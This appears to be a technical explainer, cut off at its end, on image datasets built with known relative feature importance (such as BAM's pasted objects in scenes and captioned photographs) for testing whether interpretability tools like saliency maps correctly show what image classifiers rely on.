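# Image datasets with known relative feature importance for testing interpretability tools

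## What feature importance means and why it is unknown for ordinary images

Interpretability tools are supposed to show which parts of an image a trained model relies on. For ordinary photographs, nobody knows what the model relies on, so nobody can check whether a tool's output is correct. Researchers therefore test the tools on image datasets with known relative feature importance. A feature is any part or property of an image that a person can name, such as a dog, a bedroom background or a watermark. Researchers paste, edit or render the images so that they can argue in advance that some feature matters more to one model than to another, and then check whether the tool's output agrees.

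The models are mostly image classifiers, which take a picture and return a score for each class on a fixed list. The raw scores are called logits. A final step usually converts them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the number for a class is the model's confidence in that class. Accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the top-scoring class is correct.

Given a photograph of a dog in a bedroom, an object classifier should output "dog" and a scene classifier should output "bedroom". Even if both classifiers are highly accurate, their accuracy doesn't show which parts of the image they rely on. The scene classifier might rely on the bed, the wallpaper or the light, or on the dog if most of the dogs in its training pictures were in bedrooms.

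An attribution method is meant to find out. It takes a model, an image and a class, and assigns each pixel, region or concept a number for its importance to the model's output. When there is one number per pixel, the result is a saliency map, which people usually view as a heat map over the picture. For the scene classifier and the class "bedroom", the common methods work like this:

- The gradient is the rate at which the "bedroom" score changes when a single pixel changes by a tiny amount.
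- Integrated Gradients averages such gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.
- Guided Backpropagation traces the score back through the network to the pixels much as the gradient does, but drops negative signals on the way.
- Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a coarse grid of learned patterns, to produce a blurry map of the regions that support the class.
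- LIME hides patches of the image in many random combinations and fits a simple linear model to the scores that result.
- SHAP treats parts of the image as players in a cooperative game and credits each with its average contribution to the score over many combinations of the others.
- TCAV scores concepts instead of pixels: from example pictures of dogs it derives a direction in the network's internal activity that stands for "dog", and it measures how often a step in that direction raises the "bedroom" score.

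These procedures can give different answers about the same prediction. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, counted 32 explanation methods across sixteen proposals for testing them on images, and found no consensus on which methods work best. This is partly because "importance" means several things.

### Three things that go by the name of importance

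One kind of feature importance is importance in the data, such as how well the presence of a dog predicts the label "bedroom" across a set of labelled photographs. It can be measured by counting, without a model. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) calls this data-centric importance. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates marginal relevance, where the feature on its own carries information about the label, from conditional relevance, where it adds information once all the other features are available. If dogs mostly sleep where the beds are, a dog by itself is a fair clue to a bedroom, but it may add nothing once the bed is in view.

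Another meaning is importance to the model, which is how much the "bedroom" score changes when the dog changes and everything else stays the same. This is a fact about one trained network. An experimenter can measure it by intervention if she can produce the same picture without the dog.

A feature can predict the label without the model using it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of each image. The stamp predicts cancer because cancer is more common among the centre's patients, but a model might use the stamp or only the medical signs, as a doctor would. Gevaert and colleagues point out that an overfitted model can also depend on features that carry no general information about the label.

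Raskutti and colleagues use a simple example to show why data alone cannot determine which features a model uses. Suppose two features always take the same value, x₁ = x₂, and the label equals that value. The models f(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ and f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ both predict the label perfectly, and in the data either feature is unnecessary given the other. Yet the first model depends on both features (its output is 0 at the point (0, 0) and 1 at the point (2, 0), though x₂ is the same), while the second does not use x₁ at all. Similarly, if the features "dog" and "bed" always appear together in images, we cannot tell from the labels or a network's accuracy which of them the network responds to.

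Zhou and colleagues stress that the numbers attribution methods produce are mathematical properties of the model's decision function, and that calling them "importance" needs justification. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly distinguishes attribution, which splits one prediction into per-feature shares, from asking how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. The shares give the effect of an intervention only under assumptions about how the data arose.

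An experiment by Raskutti and colleagues shows the difference. They explained the output of a small handwritten-digit network on ten pictures of a zero, the five on which it was most confident and the five on which it was least. For the five most confident, the gradient map was nearly blank because the output had levelled off, so a tiny change to any pixel hardly moved it. Integrated Gradients, which also samples fainter versions of the image, returned large values for the same pictures. The blank map correctly shows the effect of tiny changes, but it doesn't mean that no part of the digit mattered.

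Raskutti and colleagues conclude from cases like this that researchers should benchmark attribution methods against one another only if the methods target the same notion of relevance. Zhou and colleagues give the usual reply to this serious objection, which is that people use these tools to learn what the model depends on, so a map that highlights something the model ignores completely is a bad explanation under any definition of relevance.

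One can measure a suspected artefact's importance to a model without an interpretability tool, by comparing the model's predictions on images with and without the artefact. But Zhou and colleagues note that for almost any real dataset nobody can list every possible artefact beforehand, which is why people want attribution methods. The comparison also needs matched pairs of images, and a photograph of a dog in a bedroom does not come with one of the same bedroom without the dog.

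### Plausible and correct explanations

Looking at a saliency map is the easiest way to judge it, but this can lead people to trust a map that is wrong. For example, most people would approve of a map that highlights the bed for the class "bedroom", even if the classifier was responding to a dog in the image.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. (Faithfulness is also called fidelity or correctness.) They hold that human judgement should have no part in measuring faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, since they would not need one if they understood the model. For the same reason, people cannot label an image with the correct importance of each feature.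 If an annotator outlines an object such as a bed, the outline records what the annotator thinks should matter, which may not be what the model uses.

Testing whether explanations make users better at their task does not show whether the explanations are faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical text classifier with a heat map rigged to highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the classifier works.

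Visual appeal has probably shaped the methods themselves. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. It won favour over the plain gradient because its maps look cleaner, but Zhou and colleagues observe that it is unclear whether saliency maps should be smooth. Yang and Kim (2019) likewise note in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that an object's outline can look striking on a map but have no bearing on the prediction.

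Studies with people still have value, but they measure something other than correctness and cost more, so Yang and Kim propose running tests of correctness first. The German research centre DFKI says in its online catalogue of evaluation methods that the right answer for such tests has to come from the way the data were made. Answers from annotators test only plausibility.

### The trouble with deleting pixels

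There is an automatic test that needs no human opinion. Delete the pixels that the attribution method rates highest, and see how far the model's score falls. In the version that Gevaert and colleagues use, the result is the average score over successive deletions,

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} m(x_k)_c$$

where x_k is the image without its k highest-rated pixels, m(x_k)_c is the model's score for class c on what is left, and L is the largest number of pixels that the tester deletes. A low average counts in the method's favour, since it means that the score fell fast.

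Pixels cannot be deleted from an image, only overwritten with grey, black or noise. This produces images unlike those the network was trained on, such as a bedroom with a grey hole in it. When the network's confidence drops, the cause may be the loss of an important feature or the unfamiliarity of the altered image, and Yang and Kim see no way to tell which. Gevaert and colleagues keep the test but overwrite at most 15% of the pixels to limit this problem. They also cite earlier work in which the choice of filler and the order of deletion strongly affected the scores.

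Remove And Retrain, a procedure from Hooker and colleagues, retrains the model on the overwritten pictures so that its training data includes overwritten areas. However, the test then measures a different network from the one the attribution method was explaining, and the new network may rely on different features. Zhou and colleagues describe a case where a model uses only feature x₁ and the attribution method correctly picks out x₁, but a retrained model reaches the same accuracy from x₂. The test then counts the correct attribution as a mistake. Gevaert and colleagues also warn that the shape and position of the overwritten area may still be informative, as when a grey patch has the outline of the dog it covers.

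The deletion test can also mislead when the pictures look natural. If a photograph shows two dogs and the object classifier needs only one of them, removing either one does not change the classifier's confidence, so the test rates whichever dog is removed first as unimportant. Zhou and colleagues state this for any model that computes a logical "or". Yang and Kim argue more generally that deletion tests assume a single set of important features, when there may be several.

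The objection about strange pictures is much weaker if removing the dog leaves an image like those the network was trained on. Someone who made the picture by pasting a dog into a bedroom photo can use the original photo as the version without the dog.

### Absolute and relative importance

The importance of region r in image x to model f can be written as I(f, x, r). An absolute claim gives the value of I, for example that the dog accounts for 30% of the "bedroom" score, or for none of it. A relative claim is an inequality between two values of I, meaning only that a feature matters more in one case than in another. There are three useful ways to choose the two values.

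Let f_o be the object classifier and f_s the scene classifier, both given the same picture x of a dog in a scene. The dog should be more important for f_o, whose task is to name it, so I(f_o, x, dog) > I(f_s, x, dog).

We can compare the importance of the same region in two inputs to one model. Here, the scene classifier is given the bedroom with and without a pasted dog. If pasted objects appeared equally often in every scene class during training, the dog carries no information about the scene, whereas the part of the bedroom it covers might. The region should therefore matter less to the classifier when the dog is in it. Yang and Kim introduce the idea with a plain grey square pasted onto every training image of every class. Nobody would expect the square to matter more than the pixels underneath, and the same reasoning applies to a dog, although a dog is far more likely to mislead a person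 looking at the map.

Within a single image, the bed should matter more to the scene classifier than the dog does: I(f_s, x, bed) > I(f_s, x, dog). People make this comparison when they look at a heat map, but it is the hardest to guarantee, because the classifier may rely on the wallpaper and use neither feature, and because the two features differ in size and position. BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), Yang and Kim's dataset with its models and metrics, instead relies on comparisons between models and between inputs.

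Claims about relative importance are easier to establish than absolute ones, mainly because the experimenter creates the difference. She can choose which labels two networks learn from and how often dogs appear in their training images, though she cannot read the dog's importance directly from a network's internals. A relative claim can also hold under different definitions of importance. An absolute value needs a unit and a baseline, and gradients and SHAP values share neither, but under most reasonable definitions a dog matters more to a network trained to classify objects than to one trained to classify scenes. An exception can arise when the object classifier's output has levelled off, because a test that uses tiny changes could then reverse the order. Even claiming that a feature has zero importance is risky, since a dog that carries no information about the scene may still change the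 score slightly, and a tool that assigned it a small importance would then be right.

A relative claim does not specify how large the gap in importance should be. It is also still a prediction about what training will produce, and it can be wrong.

### The statistical measure of the same name

"Relative feature importance" has another meaning in statistics, from König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*. Their measure concerns one fixed model and one feature, and "relative" means relative to a set G of other variables that the analyst chooses. The analyst replaces the feature with random values that keep its relationship to the variables in G and break its relationship to everything else, including the label. The measure is the resulting rise in the model's average error:

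$$\mathrm{RFI}_j^G = \mathcal{R}\big(Y, f(X_R, \tilde{X}_j^G)\big) - \mathcal{R}\big(Y, f(X_j, X_R)\big)$$

Here X_j is the feature, X̃_j^G is its random replacement, X_R is the model's remaining features, Y is the label and 𝓡 is the average error. When G is empty, this is permutation importance, which shuffles the feature's values independently of the other features. It becomes conditional importance when G contains all the remaining features, and then it measures what the feature adds to the rest. Researchers can answer more specific questions by choosing a G between these extremes, and G can include variables that are not inputs to the model.

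In one simulation, König and colleagues fitted a linear model to three features and left a fourth variable, C, out of the training data. The model gave the third feature a weight of 0.67, and shuffling that feature freely raised the error. But the feature had no importance relative to C, because it was connected with the label only through C. Measured this way, the second feature lost some of its importance and the first lost none.

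*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) notes that König's measure can differ from zero for a feature with no association with the label, and that a value of zero does not in general prove independence. The paper on *xplainfi* (2026), a software package that implements measures of this family, adds that they do not show that a feature causes the label. For the dog in the bedroom, König's measure would measure how much worse the scene classifier does across many photographs when dogs appear at random, except that they still appear near beds as often as before. The image benchmarks instead compare how much the dog matters to different networks or in different pictures, without a set G to choose.

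## Building images that carry both an object label and a scene label

BAM compares a network that classifies objects with a network that classifies scenes, so it needs images that have a correct label of each kind. Yang and Kim make these images by cutting objects out of photographs in one collection and pasting them into photographs from another. For example, an image of a dog pasted into a bedroom has the object label "dog" and the scene label "bedroom".

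### Making the composites

The objects come from MSCOCO (usually called COCO), a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs with pixel-by-pixel outlines of the objects in them. The scenes come from MiniPlaces, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of place. Yang and Kim use ten object classes, including dog, truck and zebra, and ten scene classes, including bedroom, bowling alley and bamboo forest.

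They first discard scene photographs that already contain one of the ten kinds of object. Such objects tend to suit the place, so keeping them would make the object a clue to the scene again. It would also put two objects in an image that has only one object label.

They then resize each cut-out to between a third and a half of the scene image and paste it at a random location. If the fraction refers to side length, an object in a scene 128 pixels wide measures 43 to 64 pixels, and a square box of that size covers between a ninth and a quarter of the image. Each of the 100 pairings of object and scene has 1,000 images, for a total of 100,000.

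The *BAM* code package stores the same pictures in two folders, one with object labels and one with scene labels. Each has 90,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for validation. For the validation pictures, it also includes the coordinates of the object's corners and a mask of the object's pixels. A tester can use the mask to add up the importance that a saliency map assigns to the object, without needing a person to locate it. The package also includes scenes without pasted objects, so testers can compare the same region with and without an object.

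In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) built a larger version of BAM called eBAM and found that a huge number of COCO cut-outs were defective, often tiny patches that nobody could recognise. They placed each cut-out on a black background, ran an object detector on it, and kept it only if the detector gave the correct label with more than 50% confidence. They then dropped classes with fewer than 500 surviving cut-outs, which left 53 of COCO's 80 object classes. Combining these with all 100 MiniPlaces scenes gave 5,300 pairings and about 2.6 million training pictures. The detector had been trained on COCO, so it may have accepted some poor cut-outs.

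Li and colleagues also screened the scenes, discarding any in which the detector found an object with more than 50% confidence. This is stricter than Yang and Kim's rule. Because "bed" is a COCO class, this rule keeps a bedroom scene only if the detector misses the bed. Screening only for the objects to be pasted seems better.

### Two networks trained on the same pictures

Yang and Kim train two networks on the composites, f_o with the object labels and f_s with the scene labels. Both are ResNet-50s, a standard 50-layer image classifier, and both start from the same weights, learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yang and Kim then fine-tune each network by training all its layers further on the composites.

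Both networks therefore have the same pictures, design and starting weights. If the dog affects one network's predictions more than the other's, the difference must come from the labels or from chance variation in training.

The argument that the object should matter more to f_o has three premises:

1. In the training pictures, the object class carries no information about the scene class, and the scene class carries none about the object class.
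2. Training strengthens a network's use of a feature only if using it lowers the network's error on the training labels.
3. Both networks learn their tasks.

The third premise says that f_o can classify the objects, and the first says that the scenery can't help it do so, so f_o must rely on the object. The first two premises together imply that the object doesn't help f_s. So I(f_o, x, object) > I(f_s, x, object), and the same reasoning with the roles swapped shows that the scenery is more important to f_s than to f_o.

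The first premise can be checked by counting. Dogs appear in 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are bedrooms, and bedrooms make up 10,000 of the 100,000 pictures overall:

$$P(\text{bedroom} \mid \text{dog}) = \frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10} = \frac{10{,}000}{100{,}000} = P(\text{bedroom})$$

The same holds for every other pairing, so a network given only the object could name the scene no better than a network given nothing. Training a classifier usually means minimizing cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the confidence assigned to the correct class. With ten equally common scenes, the lowest cross-entropy possible without the image is ln 10, or about 2.30, and knowing the object does not lower it.

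The second premise is less certain because it describes what training tends to do. Memorisation is one way it could fail. The class "dog" is independent of the scene, but a particular cut-out of a dog may not be. If a cut-out appears in only one training picture, and that picture is a bedroom, a large network could learn to recognise that dog and answer "bedroom". This could happen even if every pairing of object and scene classes has the same number of pictures. Pasting every cut-out into all ten scene classes would prevent it.

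Yang and Kim support the third premise by measurement, since both networks classify more than nine in ten test pictures correctly.

An early version of Yang and Kim's paper had "ground truth" in its title. The later version replaced it with "relative feature importance", which fits better because the argument only ranks features by importance. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, lists BAM in a table of comparable toolkits and marks it as having no ground truth available, which is fair if ground truth means a correct importance value for each feature.

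### When one pairing is too common

Suppose that 5,500 of the 10,000 dog pictures were bedrooms and the other nine scenes had 500 each, with every other object still spread evenly across scenes. A network given only the object could answer "bedroom" for every dog picture and be right 55% of the time. On those pictures, its lowest possible cross-entropy would be about 1.68, compared with 2.12 for a network that knew only how common each scene was. A truck would make "bedroom" slightly less likely, because bedrooms would make up 14.5% of all pictures but only 10% of truck pictures. The first premise would be false, and f_s would probably learn to use the object.

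David, Liu and Fong (2020), in *Debiasing Convolutional Neural Networks via Meta Orthogonalization*, ran an experiment of this kind with BAM's pictures. They kept only trucks and zebras, pasted one or the other into every scene, and trained ResNet-50s to name the scene. They varied the share of trucks in the class "bowling alley" from 0 to 1 and kept every other class at half trucks and half zebras. Two of their measures were the gap in accuracy between bowling alleys with trucks and those with zebras, and how well a second classifier could tell trucks from zebras using only the scene network's logits. Both were lowest near an even split and rose steeply towards either extreme. This is good evidence for the second premise, since the same kind of network, trained in the same way, came to depend on the object as it became informative.

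David and colleagues also changed the ratio in all ten scene classes at once, a case they call trivial. If nine in ten pictures of every scene contain a truck, a truck still carries no information about the scene. So independence requires only the same proportions of trucks and zebras in every scene, not equal numbers of each.

Fabris, Messina and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of more than 200 datasets, that BAM's users can control how strongly each object goes with each scene. Other composite datasets have an uneven pairing built in. The best known is Waterbirds, in which researchers pasted cut-out birds onto photographs of water or forest. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of waterbirds in the training pictures are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, while the validation and test pictures have an even split. A network that used only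 the background would score 95% in training and 50% on the test. In another version, which *AIM* (2025) calls the most extreme challenge, bird and background match perfectly, so the training data give no grounds for saying that the bird should matter more than the background.

*COCOPlaces* (2023), a dataset from the Czech Technical University, also combines COCO objects with photographs of places. In one version, each of the ten classes has its own object and background. In the other, objects are paired with backgrounds at random. Only the random version could support the two-label argument.

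### Pasted edges and borrowed colours

A pasted dog has a sharper border than a photographed one, and networks can detect the difference. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, trained an object detector on indoor scenes with household products pasted in, and tested it on real photographs of kitchens. With plain pasting, the detector learned to detect flaws at the border and often made little use of the product's appearance. Its mean average precision, a standard measure of detection, was 65.9 out of 100. The score rose to 73.7 when they rendered each scene several times, changing only the treatment of the border and keeping the objects in the same places. In a similar comparison in *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023), plain pasting also performed worst, and a mixture of border treatments performed best.

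Detectors of faked faces rely on borders even more heavily. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) changed only the brightness of a face, inside either a sharp or a blurred mask. A leading detector flagged the images as fake nearly perfectly after a 10% brightness change with a sharp mask, but needed a change of about 60% to do as well with a blurred one.

In both of these tasks, the border is a shortcut because it appears wherever there is a product or a fake. Every picture in BAM's main dataset has a pasted object, so the presence of a border predicts neither the object class nor the scene class. This is no longer true if only some scene classes receive a pasted dog, as in BAM's graded datasets.

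The shape of the border depends on the object. A zebra's cut-out has a zebra's outline, and careless cutting may leave a rim of savannah grass. f_o could learn to use the outline or the grass and make little use of the stripes. The comparison between f_o and f_s would still hold for the pasted region as a whole, but a tester could not conclude that f_o relies on what a person would call the zebra. Contrast at a border also depends on the pixels on both sides, so a correct saliency map may highlight some scenery just outside the mask. BAM's design doesn't deal with either problem.

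Plain pasting keeps an object's pixels the same in every scene, so they stay independent of the scene label. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists mismatches in lighting, shadow and colour as typical flaws of pasted images. It mentions two families of remedy, one that makes colours continuous across the border and one that uses a trained model to adapt the object to its new background. Both are risky for BAM's purpose because they can make the object's pixels carry information about the scene. For example, a dog adapted to a bamboo forest may turn slightly green.

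### Hidden scenery and odd placements

The pasted dog also covers part of the bedroom. Because the dog is placed at random, no part of a scene is covered more often for one scene class than for another, so which part is covered doesn't help predict the label. But if the dog hides the bed, f_s may become less confident, and its confidence recovers when a tester removes the dog. The change in the score then combines the effect of adding a dog with the effect of hiding a bed.

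The scene classifier f_s may also depend on the object in a subtler way. Brown fur can look like a wooden floor, so a good scene classifier might benefit from detecting the dog in order to disregard those pixels. The object would then matter somewhat to f_s, even though it provides no information about which scene it is in. The ranking would still hold, because f_o depends entirely on the object.

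Random placement also produces dogs on ceilings and trucks in bedrooms. Yang and Kim accept this because the object pixels serve only to identify regions of the image. Dwibedi and colleagues trained detectors on composites that ignored lighting and layout, and the detectors still worked on images of real kitchens. So networks can learn what an object looks like from implausible pictures, but these experiments don't show that attribution methods behave the same way on composites and photographs.

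*OPA* (2021) is a dataset of pasted objects, each judged by four people for whether its size and position make sense. A classifier trained on it can pick out realistic composites, but keeping only those would make the object a clue to the scene again. A truck is rarely plausible in a bedroom, so the filter would remove most of the truck-and-bedroom pictures and leave the trucks that suit their surroundings. Filtering within each pairing and keeping the same number from each would avoid this, but some pairings might have no plausible pictures at all.

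### Networks that have already learned about dogs

ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred dog breeds, so both networks are already good at detecting dogs when fine-tuning begins. As a result, f_s might keep responding to dogs whatever the labels are.

Both networks start from the same point and inherit the same dog detectors, but these are useful only for f_o's task. If f_s initially treats dogs as slight evidence for "bedroom", training will weaken that connection, because dogs also appear in other scenes and the evidence will mislead f_s more often than it helps. Since Yang and Kim fine-tune every layer, training can also change the detectors themselves.

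But training doesn't necessarily make f_s lose the object detectors it inherited. A dog detector that has no effect on the scene scores causes no errors, and once the network makes almost no errors on its training pictures, further training does little to remove even a small effect. TCAV might then correctly find a direction for "dog" in f_s. Its result would be wrong only if it showed that the direction matters as much to the scene scores of f_s as to the object scores of f_o. Training both networks from random weights would remove the inherited detectors, but it would take more training and might lower accuracy.

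### Geometric shapes over *Where's Waldo?* pages

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent composite dataset with only one set of labels. Its six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles, drawn over crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shapes vary randomly in colour, rotation, size and position, and some are very small, to challenge methods that produce blurry maps. All six classes draw on the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background carries no information about the shape.

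Domeniconi and colleagues trained four networks of different designs, which classified about 99% of test pictures correctly. They say that under these conditions they can "reasonably assume" that the regions behind a network's decisions match the shape's mask. They then score attribution methods by how closely each method's maps resemble the mask.

This improves on BAM in some ways. A program drew the shapes, so the masks are exact and there are no defective cut-outs. The test backgrounds also differ from the training ones. Yang and Kim split their finished composites at random, which doesn't by itself prevent the same bedroom from appearing in both training and test pictures with different objects.

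The assumption is doubtful, though. Independence and high accuracy show that the network uses the shape, but not that it uses the whole shape or only the shape. Three corners may be enough to recognise a triangle. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, the network has to respond to the area inside the line, which is only background in an empty circle. If the mask marks just the line, an attribution method that correctly highlights the inside will score lower.

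This problem affects Yang and Kim's comparison less because it never requires an attribution map to match the mask. Even if f_o relies only on the dog's head, the dog can still be more important to f_o than to f_s. Someone could add the same safeguard to the shapes by training a second network to recognise something about the background page, then checking whether attribution methods give the shape more importance in the network trained to name it than in the second network. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures also lack the variety of natural scenes.

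### A recipe

Yang and Kim's package includes a script that builds their dataset, but its only release is from 2019 and the ready-made build is for Python 2. Someone starting from scratch could follow the steps below, which differ from BAM where needed to address the problems above.

1. Choose ten object classes and ten scene classes. Avoid objects that are part of what defines a scene, such as beds for bedrooms.
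2. Discard cut-outs that a detector cannot recognise on a black background, and scenes in which it finds any of the ten chosen objects.
3. Divide the cut-outs and the scene photographs into training and test groups before pasting anything. The makers of *OPA* keep both objects and backgrounds separate in this way. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) follows a similar rule for swapping backgrounds in Waterbirds, taking each new background from the same group as the original picture.
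4. Paste each cut-out into all ten scene classes, and give each scene photograph one object of every class. With 900 training cut-outs per object class and 900 training photographs per scene class, this makes 90,000 pictures, 900 for each pairing.
5. Draw the size and position at random, from the same range for every pairing. Save the mask and the untouched scene along with each composite.
6. Leave the object's colours alone. If the borders are a worry, blur some of them lightly, choosing which ones at random, and ignore a thin band around the border when adding up importance.
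7. Look for leaks. Count the pictures in each pairing, then put the objects on a black background and train a small classifier to name the scenes they came from. On test pictures it should be right about 10% of the time. A higher score means that the pasted pixels carry information about the scene.
8. Train two networks on the same pictures from the same starting weights and with the same settings, one with object labels and one with scene labels. Repeat this with several random seeds, so that chance differences between two training runs are not mistaken for an effect of the labels.
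9. Before scoring any attribution method, remove the objects from the test pictures and confirm that f_s keeps its accuracy, then remove the scenery and confirm the same for f_o.

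## Grading a feature's importance by how often and how reliably it appears

Comparing f_o and f_s is a coarse test, because the pasted object is essential to one network and nearly irrelevant to the other. An attribution method could pass it and still miss smaller differences in importance. For a finer test, researchers train a series of networks in which one feature's importance should rise or fall in steps. They can change how many classes the feature appears in, how reliably it appears with a particular class, or how easily a network can pick it up.

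### A dog in one to ten scene classes

Yang and Kim call a feature common if it appears in every training image of one or more classes, and they define its commonality, k, as the share of classes in which it does. They made ten datasets of 10,000 scene-labelled pictures each, with pasted dogs as the common feature. At k = 0.1, every bamboo forest has a dog and no other scene does. At k = 0.3, the dogs are in every bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field, and at k = 1.0 they are in every picture. They trained one scene classifier on each dataset and expected the dog to matter more when k was lower.

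They offer this ranking as an intuition, and check it by removing the dog and measuring the drop in accuracy. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what k controls. Suppose the ten scenes are equally common, so that a picture has a 1/10 chance of being a bamboo forest. Dogs appear in 10k of the ten classes, so a picture with a dog has a 1/(10k) chance of being a bamboo forest. The dog's evidence for "bamboo forest", in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two:

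$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{bamboo forest}\mid\text{dog})}{P(\text{bamboo forest})}=\log_2\frac{1/(10k)}{1/10}=\log_2\frac{1}{k}$$

Each bit of evidence doubles the probability, so the 3.32 bits the dog supplies at k = 0.1 raise a one-in-ten chance to certainty. The dog supplies 1 bit at k = 0.5 and none at k = 1.0.

A missing dog is evidence too. A picture without one must come from the remaining 10(1 − k) classes, which gives each of them log₂(1/(1 − k)) bits. Averaging over all the pictures, with and without dogs, gives the mutual information between the dog's presence and the scene label:

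$$I(\text{dog};\text{scene})=k\log_2\frac{1}{k}+(1-k)\log_2\frac{1}{1-k}$$

This quantity is the binary entropy of k, and it peaks at k = 0.5.

| k | Evidence from a dog, for a class that has dogs (bits) | Evidence from no dog, for a class without dogs (bits) | Average over all pictures (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
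| 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0 | never occurs | 0 |

The intended ranking holds for pictures that contain a dog, but not for the whole dataset, where the dog is as informative at k = 0.9 as at k = 0.1 because its absence at k = 0.9 identifies the one class without dogs. Testers should therefore compare the ten networks only on pictures with a dog.

The ranking also holds if the tester removes the dog and measures the network's confidence. If a network could detect only the dog, its confidence in "bamboo forest" would fall from 1 to 0 at k = 0.1, from 0.2 to 0 at k = 0.5, and from 0.11 to 0 at k = 0.9. At k = 1.0, nothing in the training data would lead the network to change its confidence, although it was never trained on a picture without a dog.

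The main weakness of this argument is that the bits measure how much information the dog gives by itself, while real networks can also use the scenery. A network that recognises bamboo doesn't need the dog at any k, so it might make little use of the dog even at k = 0.1. Label reassignment can stop networks from relying on the scenery by replacing true labels with random ones, which the scenery doesn't predict. The number of dog pictures also changes with k, from about 1,000 at k = 0.1 to 10,000 at k = 1.0, so the networks train on the most dogs when dogs are least useful. This probably has little effect in BAM, since all the networks have already learned about dogs from ImageNet.

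### Captions that are sometimes wrong

A common feature is always present in its classes. Another way to grade importance is to make a feature appear with its class only some of the time. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) did this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV. They wrote a one-word caption at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. A noise level p sets the chance that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaces the correct caption. At p = 0, every picture of a cab has the word "cab" on it, and at p = 0.3 about 70% do. (One sentence in the paper defines p the other way round, but its examples fit this definition.) They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

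If the random words come from a long list, the word "cab" almost never appears on a zebra or a cucumber, so it is near-perfect evidence for a cab whenever it appears. With three equally common classes, a correct caption supplies log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at any noise level p below 1. Raising p lowers only the share of pictures with a correct caption, so the average over the dataset is about 1.58 × (1 − p) bits. The data therefore support a ranking by noise level over the dataset as a whole, but not among the correctly captioned pictures. BAM's data, by contrast, support a ranking by k among the pictures that contain a dog, but not over the dataset as a whole.

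Kim and colleagues tested each network on photographs without captions to find out what it relied on. A network whose accuracy stays high can classify from the photograph alone, while a drop in accuracy means it needed the caption. They call the result an approximated ground truth. It is approximate because a network that can classify from the photograph alone could still use the caption when there is one.

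For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level. As intended, the networks relied more on the photograph when the captions were less reliable. For cabs, the networks relied more on the photograph than on the caption at every noise level, even when the caption was always correct. The captions were equally reliable for both classes, so reliability alone cannot explain the difference. Perhaps cabs are easier to recognise than cucumbers.

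TCAV's scores followed this pattern. For each class, Kim and colleagues derived one direction from the photographs and another from captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels. The score for the photograph was high for cabs at every noise level, and for cucumbers it rose as the noise increased.

They then tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at maps for the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Half the maps came from Integrated Gradients and half from SmoothGrad. Each worker did six tasks on one network, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps, rated how important the photograph and the caption were on ten-point scales, and then rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

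The maps led people to the more important feature 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference or chose the wrong feature. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one of the two methods led people to the right answer, the other did not.

The network trained with 100% noise makes this result hard to dismiss. Its training captions had nothing to do with the class, so the photograph had to matter more, yet people looking at the maps for cabs saw no difference in importance between the photograph and the caption. But the study tests the maps and their readers together. Letters have sharp edges that attract the eye, and a map could give the caption little total importance and still leave it legible. Yang and Kim point out that the experiment has no numerical score for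 the maps themselves, and they designed BAM's metrics partly to supply one.

### A reliable feature that the network ignores

Another experiment shows how far a network's reliance on a feature can differ from the feature's reliability. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's effect as the average change in a classifier's output when an experimenter adds the concept and leaves everything else alone:

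$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big]$$

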